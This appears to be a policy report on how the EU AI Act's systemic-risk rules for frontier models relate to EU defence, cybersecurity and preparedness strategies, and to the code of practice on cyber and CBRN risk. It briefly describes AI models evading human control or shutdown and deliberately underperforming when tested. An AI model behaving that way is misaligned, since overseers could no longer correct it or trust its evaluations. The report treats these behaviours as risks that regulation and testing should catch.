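# Linking frontier AI risk to the EU's defence, cybersecurity and preparedness agenda

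## The EU's rules for frontier AI models and who decides on security

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models available or in development at a given time. The European Union regulates these models under the AI Act, a 2024 law that also governs many everyday uses of AI, from recruitment software to facial recognition. Since 2025, some researchers, campaigners and politicians have argued that Europe should oversee frontier models as a matter of security, because attackers could use them to break into computer networks or to build chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. By then, several national governments saw rules for AI models mainly as a burden on European firms. It is unclear whether the security argument could win back the support that these rules lost over concerns about economic growth.

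The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises frontier AI models, while national governments remain responsible for national security. The ministers who negotiate AI law in Brussels usually come from ministries for digital or economic affairs. Interior and defence ministries, along with the cyber agencies and security councils that work with them, deal with attacks and mostly meet separately.

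### What the systemic-risk rules require

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) places two layers of duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Every provider must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also document how the model works. Providers of the most capable models must also follow the systemic-risk rules, which are the subject of the dispute over security. Publishing a model under an open-source licence exempts a provider from some of the first-layer duties but not from the systemic-risk rules.

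Article 3(65) defines systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, for instance through products that other firms build on the model. A model that made it much easier to find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software could pose such a risk.

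Lawmakers gave examples in recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles. A model could lower barriers to developing CBRN weapons or help attackers discover and exploit software vulnerabilities. They also listed loss of human control, disinformation and discrimination. People who later made arguments based on security therefore had a legal basis, but they needed governments willing to keep the rules and put resources behind them.

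The law's starting point for deciding which models carry the extra duties is training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer). Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 of these operations a second, would reach that threshold in about 29 days. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, listed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models in this class. Much stronger models have since replaced all four.

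Compute is only a proxy for systemic risk, so the European Union's lawmakers allowed for exceptions both above and below the threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that its model will meet it. It may then argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. It can change the threshold as the technology develops.

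Once a model falls into this class, Article 55 requires its provider to:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its sale or its use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI models;
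- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack and theft.

The wording is broad, but the voluntary code of practice of July 2025 lists risks that signatories must always assess, including cyber offence and CBRN. Article 55 does not require a licence, so providers decide for themselves when to release a model. CSET pointed out that even under the code, providers set their own level of acceptable risk, although they must do so in advance.

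### What the Commission can do to a provider

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so providers could not be fined in the first year. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other parts of the AI Act but did not change the systemic-risk duties. It also restated that the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models.

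Under the original text of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can first request a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance. If that is insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through its programming interface, or to its source code. If testing gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can request measures to reduce the risk. It can also request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although the law calls these requests, providers that do not comply can be fined.

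According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, a page in its online guide to the law, a fine may reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider that turned over €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. For a provider with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million. Because the calculation uses worldwide turnover, a company with little business in Europe could still face a large fine. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must hear the provider. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

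Security ministries have little formal role under the AI Act's rules for frontier models. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model. National market surveillance authorities, which check products for compliance with the Act, can ask the Commission to use its powers where they need its help. Firms that build on a model can complain about its provider. A national cyber agency that suspected that attackers were using a model would have none of these routes, unless its government had also made it a market surveillance authority. Incident reports go to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to the national authorities that enforce the Act. An interior ministry would see a report only if one of those bodies passed it on.

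### Where national security begins

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Article 2(3) of the AI Act keeps to that limit by leaving member states' competences over national security untouched. It also excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public or a private body carries out the activity.

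The Act's defence exemption is limited by the word "exclusively". If an American company sells a general-purpose model to the public in the EU and a criminal gang uses it to write ransomware, the systemic-risk rules still apply to the company in full, however serious the attack, because it has put a civilian product on the European market. A defence ministry's use of the same model to plan operations would fall outside the Act, but the company would still have to meet every obligation for the model it sells to everyone else. Only a system that the company built and supplied for the ministry alone would be fully exempt.

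The text leaves unclear whether the exemption covers models as well as systems. Article 2(3) mentions only "AI systems", whereas the exclusions for scientific research name both. The European Commission's guidance on the exemption also refers to systems. A general-purpose model that a company trained solely for an intelligence service might therefore seem to stay within the rules, although the treaty would probably lead a court to the opposite result. This case has little bearing on the present dispute, which concerns models that companies sell widely.

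The line between public security, which the Act protects, and national security, which falls outside it, is harder to draw. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), by the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, explains that the Court of Justice has defined the two in similar terms, by reference to the basic interests of society and the functioning of the state. The Court treats threats to national security as severe and either present or foreseeable, and threats to public security as general and permanent. Vogiatzoglou doubts that anyone can apply this test to a product before it goes on sale. She also argues that the exclusion may conflict with *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 ruling in which the Court confined the national security exception to purely governmental activity. Under that ruling, EU rules apply when a state imposes obligations on private companies in a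 field of EU law.

Vogiatzoglou worries that governments might stretch the exclusion to cover surveillance or border control. For frontier models, the ruling tends to support the Commission. A duty on a private company to test its product for dangerous capabilities is market regulation, even when the danger is terrorism, and Vogiatzoglou notes that EU law already deals with terrorism and cyberattacks. A government that objected to the systemic-risk rules by arguing that security belongs to member states would have a weak case.

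The treaty prevents the Commission from supervising how armies use AI and from using the AI Act to make intelligence services disclose what they know about attackers. National bodies thus hold much of the evidence about real attacks, but nothing in the Act obliges them to share it with the Commission, which has the power over providers. The systemic-risk rules would work better if security ministries cooperated, but the ministries are free to refuse.

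The rules also have a gap unrelated to national security. They apply to providers that make a model available in the EU, wherever the company is based, and the Act exempts research and development before that point. The Commission therefore generally has little power over a model that a company offers only in other countries or keeps for its own staff, even though an attacker abroad could use such a model against a hospital in Lyon.

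### Which ministers decide

EU laws need the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, in which national ministers represent their governments. The Council is legally one body, but it meets in ten formations according to subject, and each government sends the minister responsible.

| Council formation | Who usually attends | Relevant files |
|---|---|---|
| Transport, Telecommunications and Energy | Digital and telecoms ministers | The AI Act, most cybersecurity laws |
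| Competitiveness | Economy, industry and research ministers | Single market, industrial policy |
| Justice and Home Affairs | Interior and justice ministers | Policing, terrorism, civil protection |
| Foreign Affairs | Foreign ministers, with defence ministers in sessions of their own | Defence, sanctions, responses to hostile states |
| Economic and Financial Affairs | Finance ministers | Stability of banks and markets |

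Telecommunications attachés negotiated most of the AI Act, and digital ministers adopted it in May 2024. The Council also separates digital policy from security below ministerial level. A committee of deputy ambassadors prepares ministers' meetings on digital policy and competitiveness, while a committee of ambassadors prepares those on home affairs, foreign affairs and finance. The Council can take a text on frontier models from working group to final vote without putting it on the agenda of any meeting that interior or defence ministers attend.

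Governments settle their negotiating instructions at home, where an interior ministry can object or ask for changes, though some governments coordinate more closely than others. The cover of the EU's final text of the AI Act carries thirteen subject codes, with TELECOM first and others for home affairs, cyber issues, internal security and police cooperation. Interior ministries had strong reasons to follow the Act because it restricts facial recognition by police, but that is little evidence that they considered its rules for AI models. On the European Commission's action plan of July 2026, the codes for cyber issues and home affairs come before TELECOM, which suggests that the Council's staff saw the plan as closer to the security ministries' work. The codes only classify documents, so they are not evidence that any minister took a position.

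The choice of Council formation matters because each government has one vote, and the minister attending usually casts it. A digital minister hears regularly from start-ups, cloud companies and industrial users about compliance costs, while an interior minister hears from police and civil protection services. Both may believe that frontier models are dangerous but weigh the danger differently against the cost of rules. Heads of government, who meet as the European Council, can override the division between ministries, but they set political direction and do not pass laws.

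### How the competitiveness argument gained ground

The competitiveness argument is the claim that the EU should cut or delay AI rules because they hold back European firms. It nearly kept binding rules for models out of the AI Act. In November 2023, in the last weeks of negotiations on the Act, the French, German and Italian governments circulated a joint paper opposing binding requirements for foundation models, as large general-purpose models were then called. They proposed that developers follow codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first, and argued that the risk lay in how people applied AI and not in the underlying technology. France and Germany each had a promising model company, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha respectively.

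France, Germany and Italy needed only one more government to block the law. The Council decides such laws by qualified majority, and four states with more than 35% of the EU's population can block a text. The three together account for roughly 47%. They accepted a compromise in December 2023. Parliament kept binding duties in the text, and negotiators reserved the heavier ones for models with systemic risk. The argument against having rules failed, but it went on to shape the debate over how strictly and how soon to apply them.

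The argument that the volume of EU technology regulation contributes to slow growth gained much greater authority in September 2024, when Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made it in his report to the Commission on European competitiveness. One of his examples was the extra requirements for general-purpose AI models above a compute threshold, which he noted some leading models had already passed. The report also discussed defence and Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers at length, but it did not treat oversight of frontier models as part of the solution to these security problems.

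The political mood had changed by the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Earlier summits, at Bletchley Park in Britain and in Seoul, had focused heavily on the dangers of frontier models. In Paris, President Emmanuel Macron promised simpler rules, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI investment. The US vice-president, JD Vance, warned European governments against excessive regulation. In the same week, the Commission dropped a proposed law on liability for harm from AI. The systemic-risk duties were due to take effect six months later, and few ministers had a political reason to defend them.

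### What would count as support

Security framing means presenting rules for frontier AI as protection against attacks and crises. It can succeed in some respects and fail in others. A government may respond to it in four ways, which differ in what they cost and in how much they reveal about the government's view of oversight.

Statements require the least commitment. A minister may call frontier AI a threat to national security, or sign conclusions that mention it, without supporting any duty on providers. Statements are still some evidence, particularly when they come from a ministry that had previously ignored the subject or when they mention the systemic-risk rules. A general warning about AI and cybercrime is much weaker evidence.

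A government may also ask for access to a model, typically so that its cyber agency or its banks can find weaknesses before attackers do. Such a request shows that officials take the model's capabilities seriously, but it is not reliable evidence of their position on regulation. A government that hopes for early access from an American company, for example, may hesitate to threaten that company with a fine.

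Funding and new institutions cost more, and what they strengthen depends on their purpose. A state might fund an AI security institute, a body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, usually without power to regulate. If the institute's findings reach the AI Office, the spending strengthens oversight. Money for patching hospital networks strengthens cyber defence, and money for a European model reduces dependence on foreign firms. Both may be sensible responses to the same threat, but neither changes the model provider's duties.

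The clearest sign is a vote for binding duties. The AI Act already contains such duties, so a vote against weakening or postponing them also counts, as does a vote to give the AI Office the staff to enforce them. Votes are also the hardest evidence to find, because the Council works largely by consensus and governments often settle their differences in private working groups. Without a recorded vote, a government's written declarations, its proposed amendments and reliable accounts of the negotiations may have to serve as evidence. Even then the reasons can remain unclear, because a government may defend the rules for AI models to protect consumers or provide legal certainty, without any particular fear of attacks.

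## The security strategies of 2024 and 2025 and the case for adding frontier AI

Between October 2024 and April 2025, a former Finnish president and then the European Commission set out how the EU should prepare for war, sabotage, disasters and organised crime. Three of their four texts mention AI, chiefly as a technology that European armies and police should use and that European industry should build. The AI Act's systemic-risk rules played no visible part in these plans. Researchers and campaigners who wanted security ministries to care about the rules had to explain for themselves how the rules related to security.

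### AI for armies and arms makers

In March 2024, Ursula von der Leyen and Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, requested the first text, *Safer Together* (Niinistö, 2024). It covers preparedness, the EU's term for anticipating crises of every kind and being ready to respond to them. *Safer Together* examines the risks facing Europe and recommends closer coordination between civilian and military authorities. According to *The Niinistö report on preparedness*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, it followed Enrico Letta's report on the single market and Mario Draghi's on competitiveness in a series for the new Commission.

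Niinistö's advice on AI concerned research. Kyiv Polytechnic Institute's *EU should strengthen dual-use research and innovation, high profile report says*, which reproduces a news article, describes his recommendation to build defence and dual-use (both civilian and military) aims into EU research on AI and quantum computing. The aim was to reduce dependence on other powers and stop Europe from falling further behind them. Niinistö's recommendation would have left the AI Act's rules unchanged, whereas Draghi, from the competitiveness camp, had already criticised the Act's extra requirements for large models.

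On 19 March 2025, the European Commission took up the same idea on a far larger scale in its *Joint White Paper for European Defence Readiness 2030* (2025). The paper presents AI as one of a handful of technologies on which both economic growth and military superiority depend. One of its seven priority areas for new capabilities covers military AI, quantum computing, cyber operations and electronic warfare. The Commission saw "ample opportunity" for Europe in robot weapons and the software to run them, and it promised a roadmap for investment in military technology, starting with AI and quantum.

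The money was to come from ReArm Europe, which the Commission expected to raise at least €800 billion for defence over four years. Up to €150 billion of this would be loans backed by the EU budget, under an instrument called SAFE, for governments to buy weapons and systems together. Most of the rest depended on looser budget rules, which would let each government spend up to an extra 1.5% of GDP on defence. Purchases of AI under SAFE faced stricter conditions than purchases of ammunition, because the Commission wanted Europe to depend less on others for complex systems. The conditions did not cover whether the underlying model had been tested for dangerous capabilities.

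The White Paper presents AI as a threat mainly because Europe's rivals might master it first. In one sentence closer to the dispute over frontier models, the European Commission wrote that the commercial spread of technology "must be reconciled with more rigid technology ecosystems" that serve national security. Advocates of structured access, in which a company releases a model only to selected users under conditions, could quote that sentence to support their case. However, the Commission attached no measure on models to it, and the surrounding passage is about a global technology race.

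The Commission favoured lighter regulation in parts of the defence agenda. It announced a package to simplify rules for the defence industry and argued that new defence technology firms needed a regulatory environment "more conducive towards risk-taking". A defence ministry that wants European companies to supply military AI quickly may therefore side with the digital ministry. A European company that sells the same general-purpose model to banks and the army can complain to both ministries about the cost of complying with the AI Act.

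### Crisis plans that leave AI out

A week after the White Paper, the European Commission's *European Preparedness Union Strategy* (2025) set out 30 key actions, ranging from early-warning systems to guidelines on household supplies for the first 72 hours of a crisis. It never mentions AI. The nearest phrase is "emerging disruptive technologies", in a list of topics for cooperation with NATO. The European Commission's *Annex to the Joint Communication on the European Preparedness Union Strategy* (2025) divides the plan into 63 actions with target dates, none of which mentions AI.

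The Commission promised a strategy covering threats of every nature and origin, but left a notable gap by not considering whether commercial software might give more people the ability to attack. It did describe state-sponsored cyberattacks as a permanent feature of Europe's situation. It also planned medical countermeasures against CBRN threats and the upkeep of an EU reserve of CBRN response equipment. These measures help after an attack or make one less damaging.

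Several of the planned actions could cover frontier AI without any new law:

- The Commission planned an EU-wide assessment of risks and threats for 2026, based on scientific analysis, national intelligence and information from businesses. It could add what the AI Office learns about the capabilities of new models.
- Under "preparedness by design", which has a target date of 2025, officials review new laws and policies for their effect on security. They could apply the same test to changes in the AI Act.
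- Regular EU-wide exercises, planned from 2026, could rehearse an AI-assisted attack on several hospitals, with model providers taking part.
- Emergency protocols with private companies, planned for 2027, mainly concern the supply of critical goods and services. They could also set out whom a cyber agency should call when it needs a provider to cut off an attacker's account.

These additions would introduce interior ministries and civil protection services to the subject, but would not give any authority power over providers. Officials who rehearsed an AI-assisted attack might conclude that someone should have tested the model before its release, or equally that hospitals need better backups.

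### AI for criminals and for police

The European Commission came closest to treating AI as a danger in *ProtectEU* (2025), its internal security strategy dated 1 April. In the introduction, it warned that cyberattacks and foreign information manipulation were becoming more common and exploiting new technologies such as AI. Later chapters deal with AI mainly as something to acquire. The Commission wanted police to receive the results of security research sooner, with priority for technologies like AI, and wanted officers and courts trained to use these technologies. It also counted AI among the strategic technologies in which Europe should strengthen its own capabilities.

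The Commission's plans against cyberattacks focus on the targets and the criminals. It urged governments to write NIS2, a 2022 directive that requires operators of critical services to manage cyber risks, into national law. It also called for more reporting of ransomware attacks to the police and more free decryption tools. Its list of recent EU cybersecurity laws omits the AI Act, even though the Act requires providers of frontier models to protect them against theft.

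In ProtectEU, the Commission attributed the increased risk from CBRN weapons to Russia's war against Ukraine. It worried about people acquiring dangerous materials, and promised training, stockpiles and an action plan for 2026. An AI model could help an attacker by supplying expertise, and controls on materials cannot stop that. Yet the strategy's passage on CBRN threats does not mention AI, despite the warning in the AI Act a year earlier.

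| Commission strategy | AI as a tool | AI as a threat | AI as an industry | Oversight of frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence White Paper | Weapons, robots and cyber operations | Rivals gaining a military lead | Loans, research funds and a technology roadmap | None |
| Preparedness Union Strategy | No mention | No mention | No mention | None |
| ProtectEU | Police work and courts | Cyberattacks and information manipulation | A strategic technology to develop in Europe | None in its plans on cyberattacks, CBRN threats or organised crime |

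ProtectEU contains a useful precedent for advocates of oversight. In it, the Commission called for rigorous enforcement of the Digital Services Act, under which very large online platforms must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to public security. The Commission therefore accepted that duties on private technology companies can serve internal security, even when digital-policy officials enforce them. The AI Act's systemic-risk rules have a similar structure, so the same reasoning could apply to AI model providers.

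The Commission also promised to identify the security implications of new and revised proposals from the start and throughout negotiations. The European Parliament's briefing for members, *The new European internal security strategy* (2025), describes security as a consideration for all new EU laws. When the Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, advocates could cite its promise and ask how the changes would affect security.

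The Council's subject codes are weak evidence that officials handled these matters separately. ProtectEU carries the TELECOM and DIGIT codes along with almost forty others. The White Paper and the Preparedness Union Strategy carry neither, although both deal with cyber threats.

Later in 2025 the Commission did describe frontier AI as advancing faster than any earlier technology and creating new security challenges, according to CADE's *The EU’s 2025 Strategic Foresight Report*, an article by a civil society project on digital policy. The Commission's response included some governance initiatives, but much of it was still industrial policy, such as greater European autonomy in foundational models and investment in research infrastructure.

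### What think tanks and campaigners asked for

In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) asked the Commission President to treat advanced AI as a central question of European strategy. They wrote for RAND Europe, a non-profit research institute, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work. They thought such systems could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040 or earlier, but stressed how uncertain this range was.

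They asked for another report, modelled on Draghi's. Von der Leyen would appoint a leader with great political authority and technical credibility, supported by an expert team with access to the necessary information. The team would finish within months and present its conclusions to the heads of government in the European Council at a dedicated event. It would also specify which measures need EU coordination and which need national leadership. This division matters because, as Negele and colleagues observed, national governments control many of the relevant means in defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure but have no clear mechanism for using them together.

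It was sensible to address the request to the Commission President and heads of government, because this bypasses the digital ministers who negotiate AI law. Von der Leyen had also shown interest. Negele and colleagues quote a 2025 speech in which she said that EU budget planners had expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year."

They warned that AGI could help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction, and noted that existing models had already enabled largely autonomous cyberattacks. They gave Europe's weak position as much attention as misuse. Europe had about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, against roughly 75% in the United States, and 6% of global venture funding for AI. They estimated that European models trailed American and Chinese ones by six to twelve months. They also found that European governments knew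 too little about frontier AI. Germany did not take part in key international forums on AI safety, and the AI Office had a fairly large staff but a narrow mandate and a limited budget.

The proposed report would therefore have had to cover access to foreign models, investment in European ones, labour markets and global governance, as well as new security threats. A government could support all of this and still want weaker systemic-risk rules. Negele and colleagues recommended an inquiry rather than particular measures, which made the proposal easier to accept, but support for it would be little evidence that a government favours oversight.

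Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, addressed a different danger, the loss of control over AI systems. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (November 2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues distinguished three degrees of lost control by the severity and duration of the harm. They recommended limiting where advanced systems operate, which tools they can reach and what they may do without permission. A ministry responsible for power grids could apply this advice to grid operators even if it had no say over the companies that train the models.

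Other groups addressed governments in general. In September 2025 The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, helped launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that should never be permitted. Letta signed the call. A month later the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Both appeals go well beyond the AI Act and do not depend on the EU's defence or preparedness plans.

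In March 2025, some members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology and security, about the draft code of practice for general-purpose models. They objected that the draft made it optional for companies to assess several risks, including risks to fundamental rights. They were defending the rules for these models and feared that a focus on a few catastrophic dangers would narrow them.

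All of these requests were public advice or open appeals, so they do not show that anyone lobbied an interior or defence ministry, or that a ministry changed its position as a result. Evidence of lobbying would be a published record of a meeting, a letter released under a transparency law or an official's account of a conversation. Commissioners have to disclose their meetings with lobbyists, but the rules for national ministries vary widely, so contacts with them are harder to trace. Personal contacts between the people making these requests are not evidence of a joint campaign either. For example, Negele and colleagues thank Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, but add that the people they thank do not necessarily agree with them.

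### The argument in four steps

The security case for oversight has four steps: frontier models give attackers uplift (ability beyond what other tools and sources already provide), the resulting harm crosses borders, national defences are not enough to stop it, and oversight of the models reduces the risk. A ministry has to accept all four before the argument gives it a reason to support the systemic-risk rules.

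By early 2026 the first step already had considerable support. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, warned that people could misuse civilian AI for cyberattacks, influence operations and weapons development. Professional Security, a British trade magazine, quoted an AI safety report as finding that AI can make cyberattacks "easier or faster" for attackers of varying skill levels. A criminal gang that already knows how to break into networks can attack more targets if a model speeds up the work. A model can also enable novices to carry out attacks that they could not have managed at all without it. For biological weapons, enabling novices is usually the greater worry, because few people have the necessary skills. The cyber part of the first step became much harder to dispute after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026.

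The second step is the least controversial. The European Commission observed in the White Paper that cyberattacks cross borders. Infectious diseases do too. A provider also usually offers the same model throughout the single market, so a government that regulated it alone would bear the political burden while its neighbours shared the benefit. These are good reasons to act at EU level, but they apply equally to shared vaccine stocks or a common system for reporting software flaws, so they do not favour model rules over other joint measures.

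ProtectEU supplies much of the evidence for the third step. The European Commission put the EU's shortage of cybersecurity workers at 299,000 and complained that governments had not done enough to carry out the 5G security measures they had agreed. Faster attacks would further strain defences that are already understaffed. A minister could reasonably conclude that the state should fix those defences first. An advocate of model oversight therefore has to show either that the defences cannot improve fast enough or that some attacks would succeed even against good ones.

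The systemic-risk rules could reduce risk in several ways. Testing before release may reveal that a model can find serious flaws in common software, so the provider can add safeguards or delay release until others have repaired the flaws. Protecting the model against theft keeps criminals and foreign states from running a copy without safeguards. Reports of serious incidents help the AI Office see a pattern that no single victim would notice.

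How much these measures achieve depends on how attackers respond. Suppose that a hundred attacks would succeed only with help from a frontier model, and that in seventy of them the attacker would choose a model covered by the EU's rules. If safeguards stopped half of those seventy, oversight would prevent thirty-five attacks. If fifteen of the thwarted attackers then succeeded with another model, it would prevent only twenty. These figures are invented, but they show that oversight achieves less when attackers use models outside the rules, when safeguards are weak and when attackers can easily switch models.

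Models that anyone can download are the hardest to oversee. Developers cannot recall copies that people have already saved, and users can remove the safeguards from those copies. Oversight therefore has to work before release.

### Why a ministry might prefer something else

A security ministry can accept the threat and still put its money and political effort into patching, access or a European model. Patching appeals because a repaired flaw stays closed to every attacker, whatever model they use and wherever its maker is based. The ministry's own cyber agency can also organise much of the work without asking Brussels or an American company. But patching can take too long. A hospital may run equipment for years after the manufacturer stops updating it, while a model that finds a flaw in an afternoon leaves less time to respond.

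This alternative is much weaker against biological attacks. States can stockpile medicines and improve disease surveillance, but they cannot remove every human vulnerability to a new pathogen, and a vaccine takes time to develop and produce. Stopping a model from helping to make the pathogen is therefore worth more than stopping it from finding a software flaw that a vendor could repair. Advocates who rely on cyberattacks because ministries understand them best are choosing the example where the alternatives to oversight are strongest.

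Access gives defenders the same capability as attackers, ideally before attackers have it. But this head start is useful only while the provider withholds the model from everyone else. If no public authority has a role, the provider decides how long that period lasts and which hospitals, banks and agencies may take part. A ministry that begins by asking for access may therefore come to want rules on release, though it can also try to settle the matter in a private agreement.

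A European model would protect governments if a foreign supplier or state cut off their access. It would not stop a criminal from using an American or Chinese model, and an equally capable European model would need the same safeguards. Negele and colleagues estimate that Europe has about 5% of global AI computing capacity, so it would also need years of investment before most users could rely on a European model. Ministers may still have good industrial reasons to pay for one.

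These measures are compatible with oversight, and in places they depend on it. A cyber agency can patch more efficiently if it knows from a provider's tests what kinds of flaw a new model finds. But ministers have limited budgets and limited influence over their colleagues, so an interior minister may see little reason to use that influence on a law that another ministry negotiates. The fourth step has to show that oversight adds enough to justify a dispute inside the minister's own government.

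### Objections to the security framing

People who support strong AI rules also have reason to distrust this argument, because a focus on attacks favours misuse over harms that have no attacker, such as discrimination or a model acting outside human control. The members of Parliament who wrote to Virkkunen had seen how easily this could happen when the code was being drafted. Defenders of the security framing can reply that the duties in the AI Act cover all these risks, whatever argument persuades a minister to support those duties. Security can also mean more than protection from attack. SIPRI includes the damage that generative AI does to public trust and political institutions, even when nobody intends it, and the all-hazards approach of the Preparedness Union Strategy can cover accidents as well as attacks.

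That reply works better for the law than for its enforcement. The AI Office has limited staff, and if governments value it mainly for protection against cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, it will have reason to focus its hiring and investigations on those threats. It could then delay a discrimination case even though the legal duty had not changed. It might give loss of control more attention, since tests for dangerous autonomy use some of the same expertise as tests for cyber capabilities.

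Another objection is that decisions could pass to security ministries and intelligence services, whose judgement is hard for outsiders to check because they work with classified information. The European Commission's 2025 plans already limited access to its threat assessment, which would inform commissioners meeting as a "Security College" but reach Parliament and the Council only "when relevant". If security bodies took over the assessment of frontier models, a company or campaign group that disagreed with a finding might never learn the reasons for it.

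Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a detailed account of how a model helped testers design a pathogen would be dangerous. The AI Act offers a workable compromise in which security bodies can provide evidence, while the AI Office keeps the power to act and the EU's Court of Justice can review the fines. Governments would put this arrangement at risk if they moved the decisions to a security agency, and advocates of the systemic-risk rules do not need to ask for that change.

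Governments can also use the security argument to justify exemptions for themselves, a danger Vogiatzoglou saw in the AI Act's national security exclusion. ProtectEU gives some grounds for this concern, since in it the European Commission wanted police to use AI sooner and promised a roadmap on lawful access to encrypted data. An interior minister told that AI is a serious security matter may conclude that his own services need more freedom to use it.

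Advocates can answer that a company's duty to test its model is separate from a police force's freedom to use one, and that a government can be strict about both. The two are clearly separate in law, but less so in negotiations, where ministers trade one concession for another. An interior ministry might agree to defend the systemic-risk rules in exchange for fewer limits on facial recognition, and civil rights groups would have good reason to oppose that bargain. To keep these groups' support, advocates would have to say in advance that they want oversight of providers without new exemptions for the state, even if this makes the proposal less attractive to the ministries they are trying to persuade.

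## Cyber and CBRN misuse in the code of practice, the AI Office and biosecurity policy

On 10 July 2025 the Commission published the code of practice, which calls for providers of frontier models to assess cyber and CBRN risks in every case. The AI Act mentions both risks in a recital, but its binding articles leave providers to work out which systemic risks to assess. Providers can show that they meet their legal duties by signing and following the code, but those that do not sign must show this another way.

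Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the code. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments on testing, safeguards, reporting and protection against theft. About 1,000 people took part in the wider drafting process. Two groups that track lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that large technology companies had privileged access. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, they found that American companies made up nearly half of the organisations invited to special workshops for providers. The Commission replied that everyone had an equal chance to take part.

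The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records that the AI Board, on which each member state has a representative, confirmed the code as an adequate way to show compliance. This is only modest evidence that national governments support security oversight, because the board endorsed the code as a whole, including its chapters on copyright and transparency.

### The four risks

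Signatories whose models fall under the systemic-risk rules must always assess four risks:

- **CBRN:** the model makes it much easier for attackers to develop, obtain or use such weapons, or greatly increases the harm they could do. The definition also covers accidents.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by finding software flaws automatically or by letting one attacker hit many targets.
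- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Samwald and colleagues based this list on recital 110 of the AI Act and on international approaches to AI safety. The security risks therefore entered the code through AI policy, with no visible contribution from the EU's defence and preparedness strategies.

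The final text only partly addressed the concern of the members of Parliament who had written to Virkkunen in March 2025. Signatories must always analyse the four named risks. They must also consider discrimination, privacy and threats to democratic processes when they look for other systemic risks, but they can conclude that a particular model poses no systemic risk in these areas.

### What a provider must do about cyber offence

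Suppose a company is about to release a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. It must complete a safety and security framework, a document that explains how it manages risk across all its models, at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of completing the framework.

In the framework, the company divides cyber risk into tiers. Each tier must describe a measurable level of capability, and at least one must lie beyond what the model can do now. For example, the company might set one tier at helping a novice exploit known flaws and a higher one at breaking into a well-defended network without human help. It must say which safeguards each tier would require and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. Tiers are compulsory for the four named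 risks, but a company may use other criteria for less clear-cut risks, such as threats to democratic processes.

The company then describes how an attack might unfold and tests whether the model could help. The tests must be at least state of the art and include open-ended probing for unexpected abilities. Testers must work at least as hard as a real attacker would to draw out the model's abilities, with similar tools. They must also guard against the model deliberately performing badly when it detects a test. Samwald and colleagues considered 20 business days enough for most evaluations.

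The company uses the results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, adds a safety margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess the risk again. It could train the model to refuse certain requests, filter requests and answers, or release the model to vetted users first, which is known as structured access. The code therefore recognised limited release as a safeguard nine months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos.

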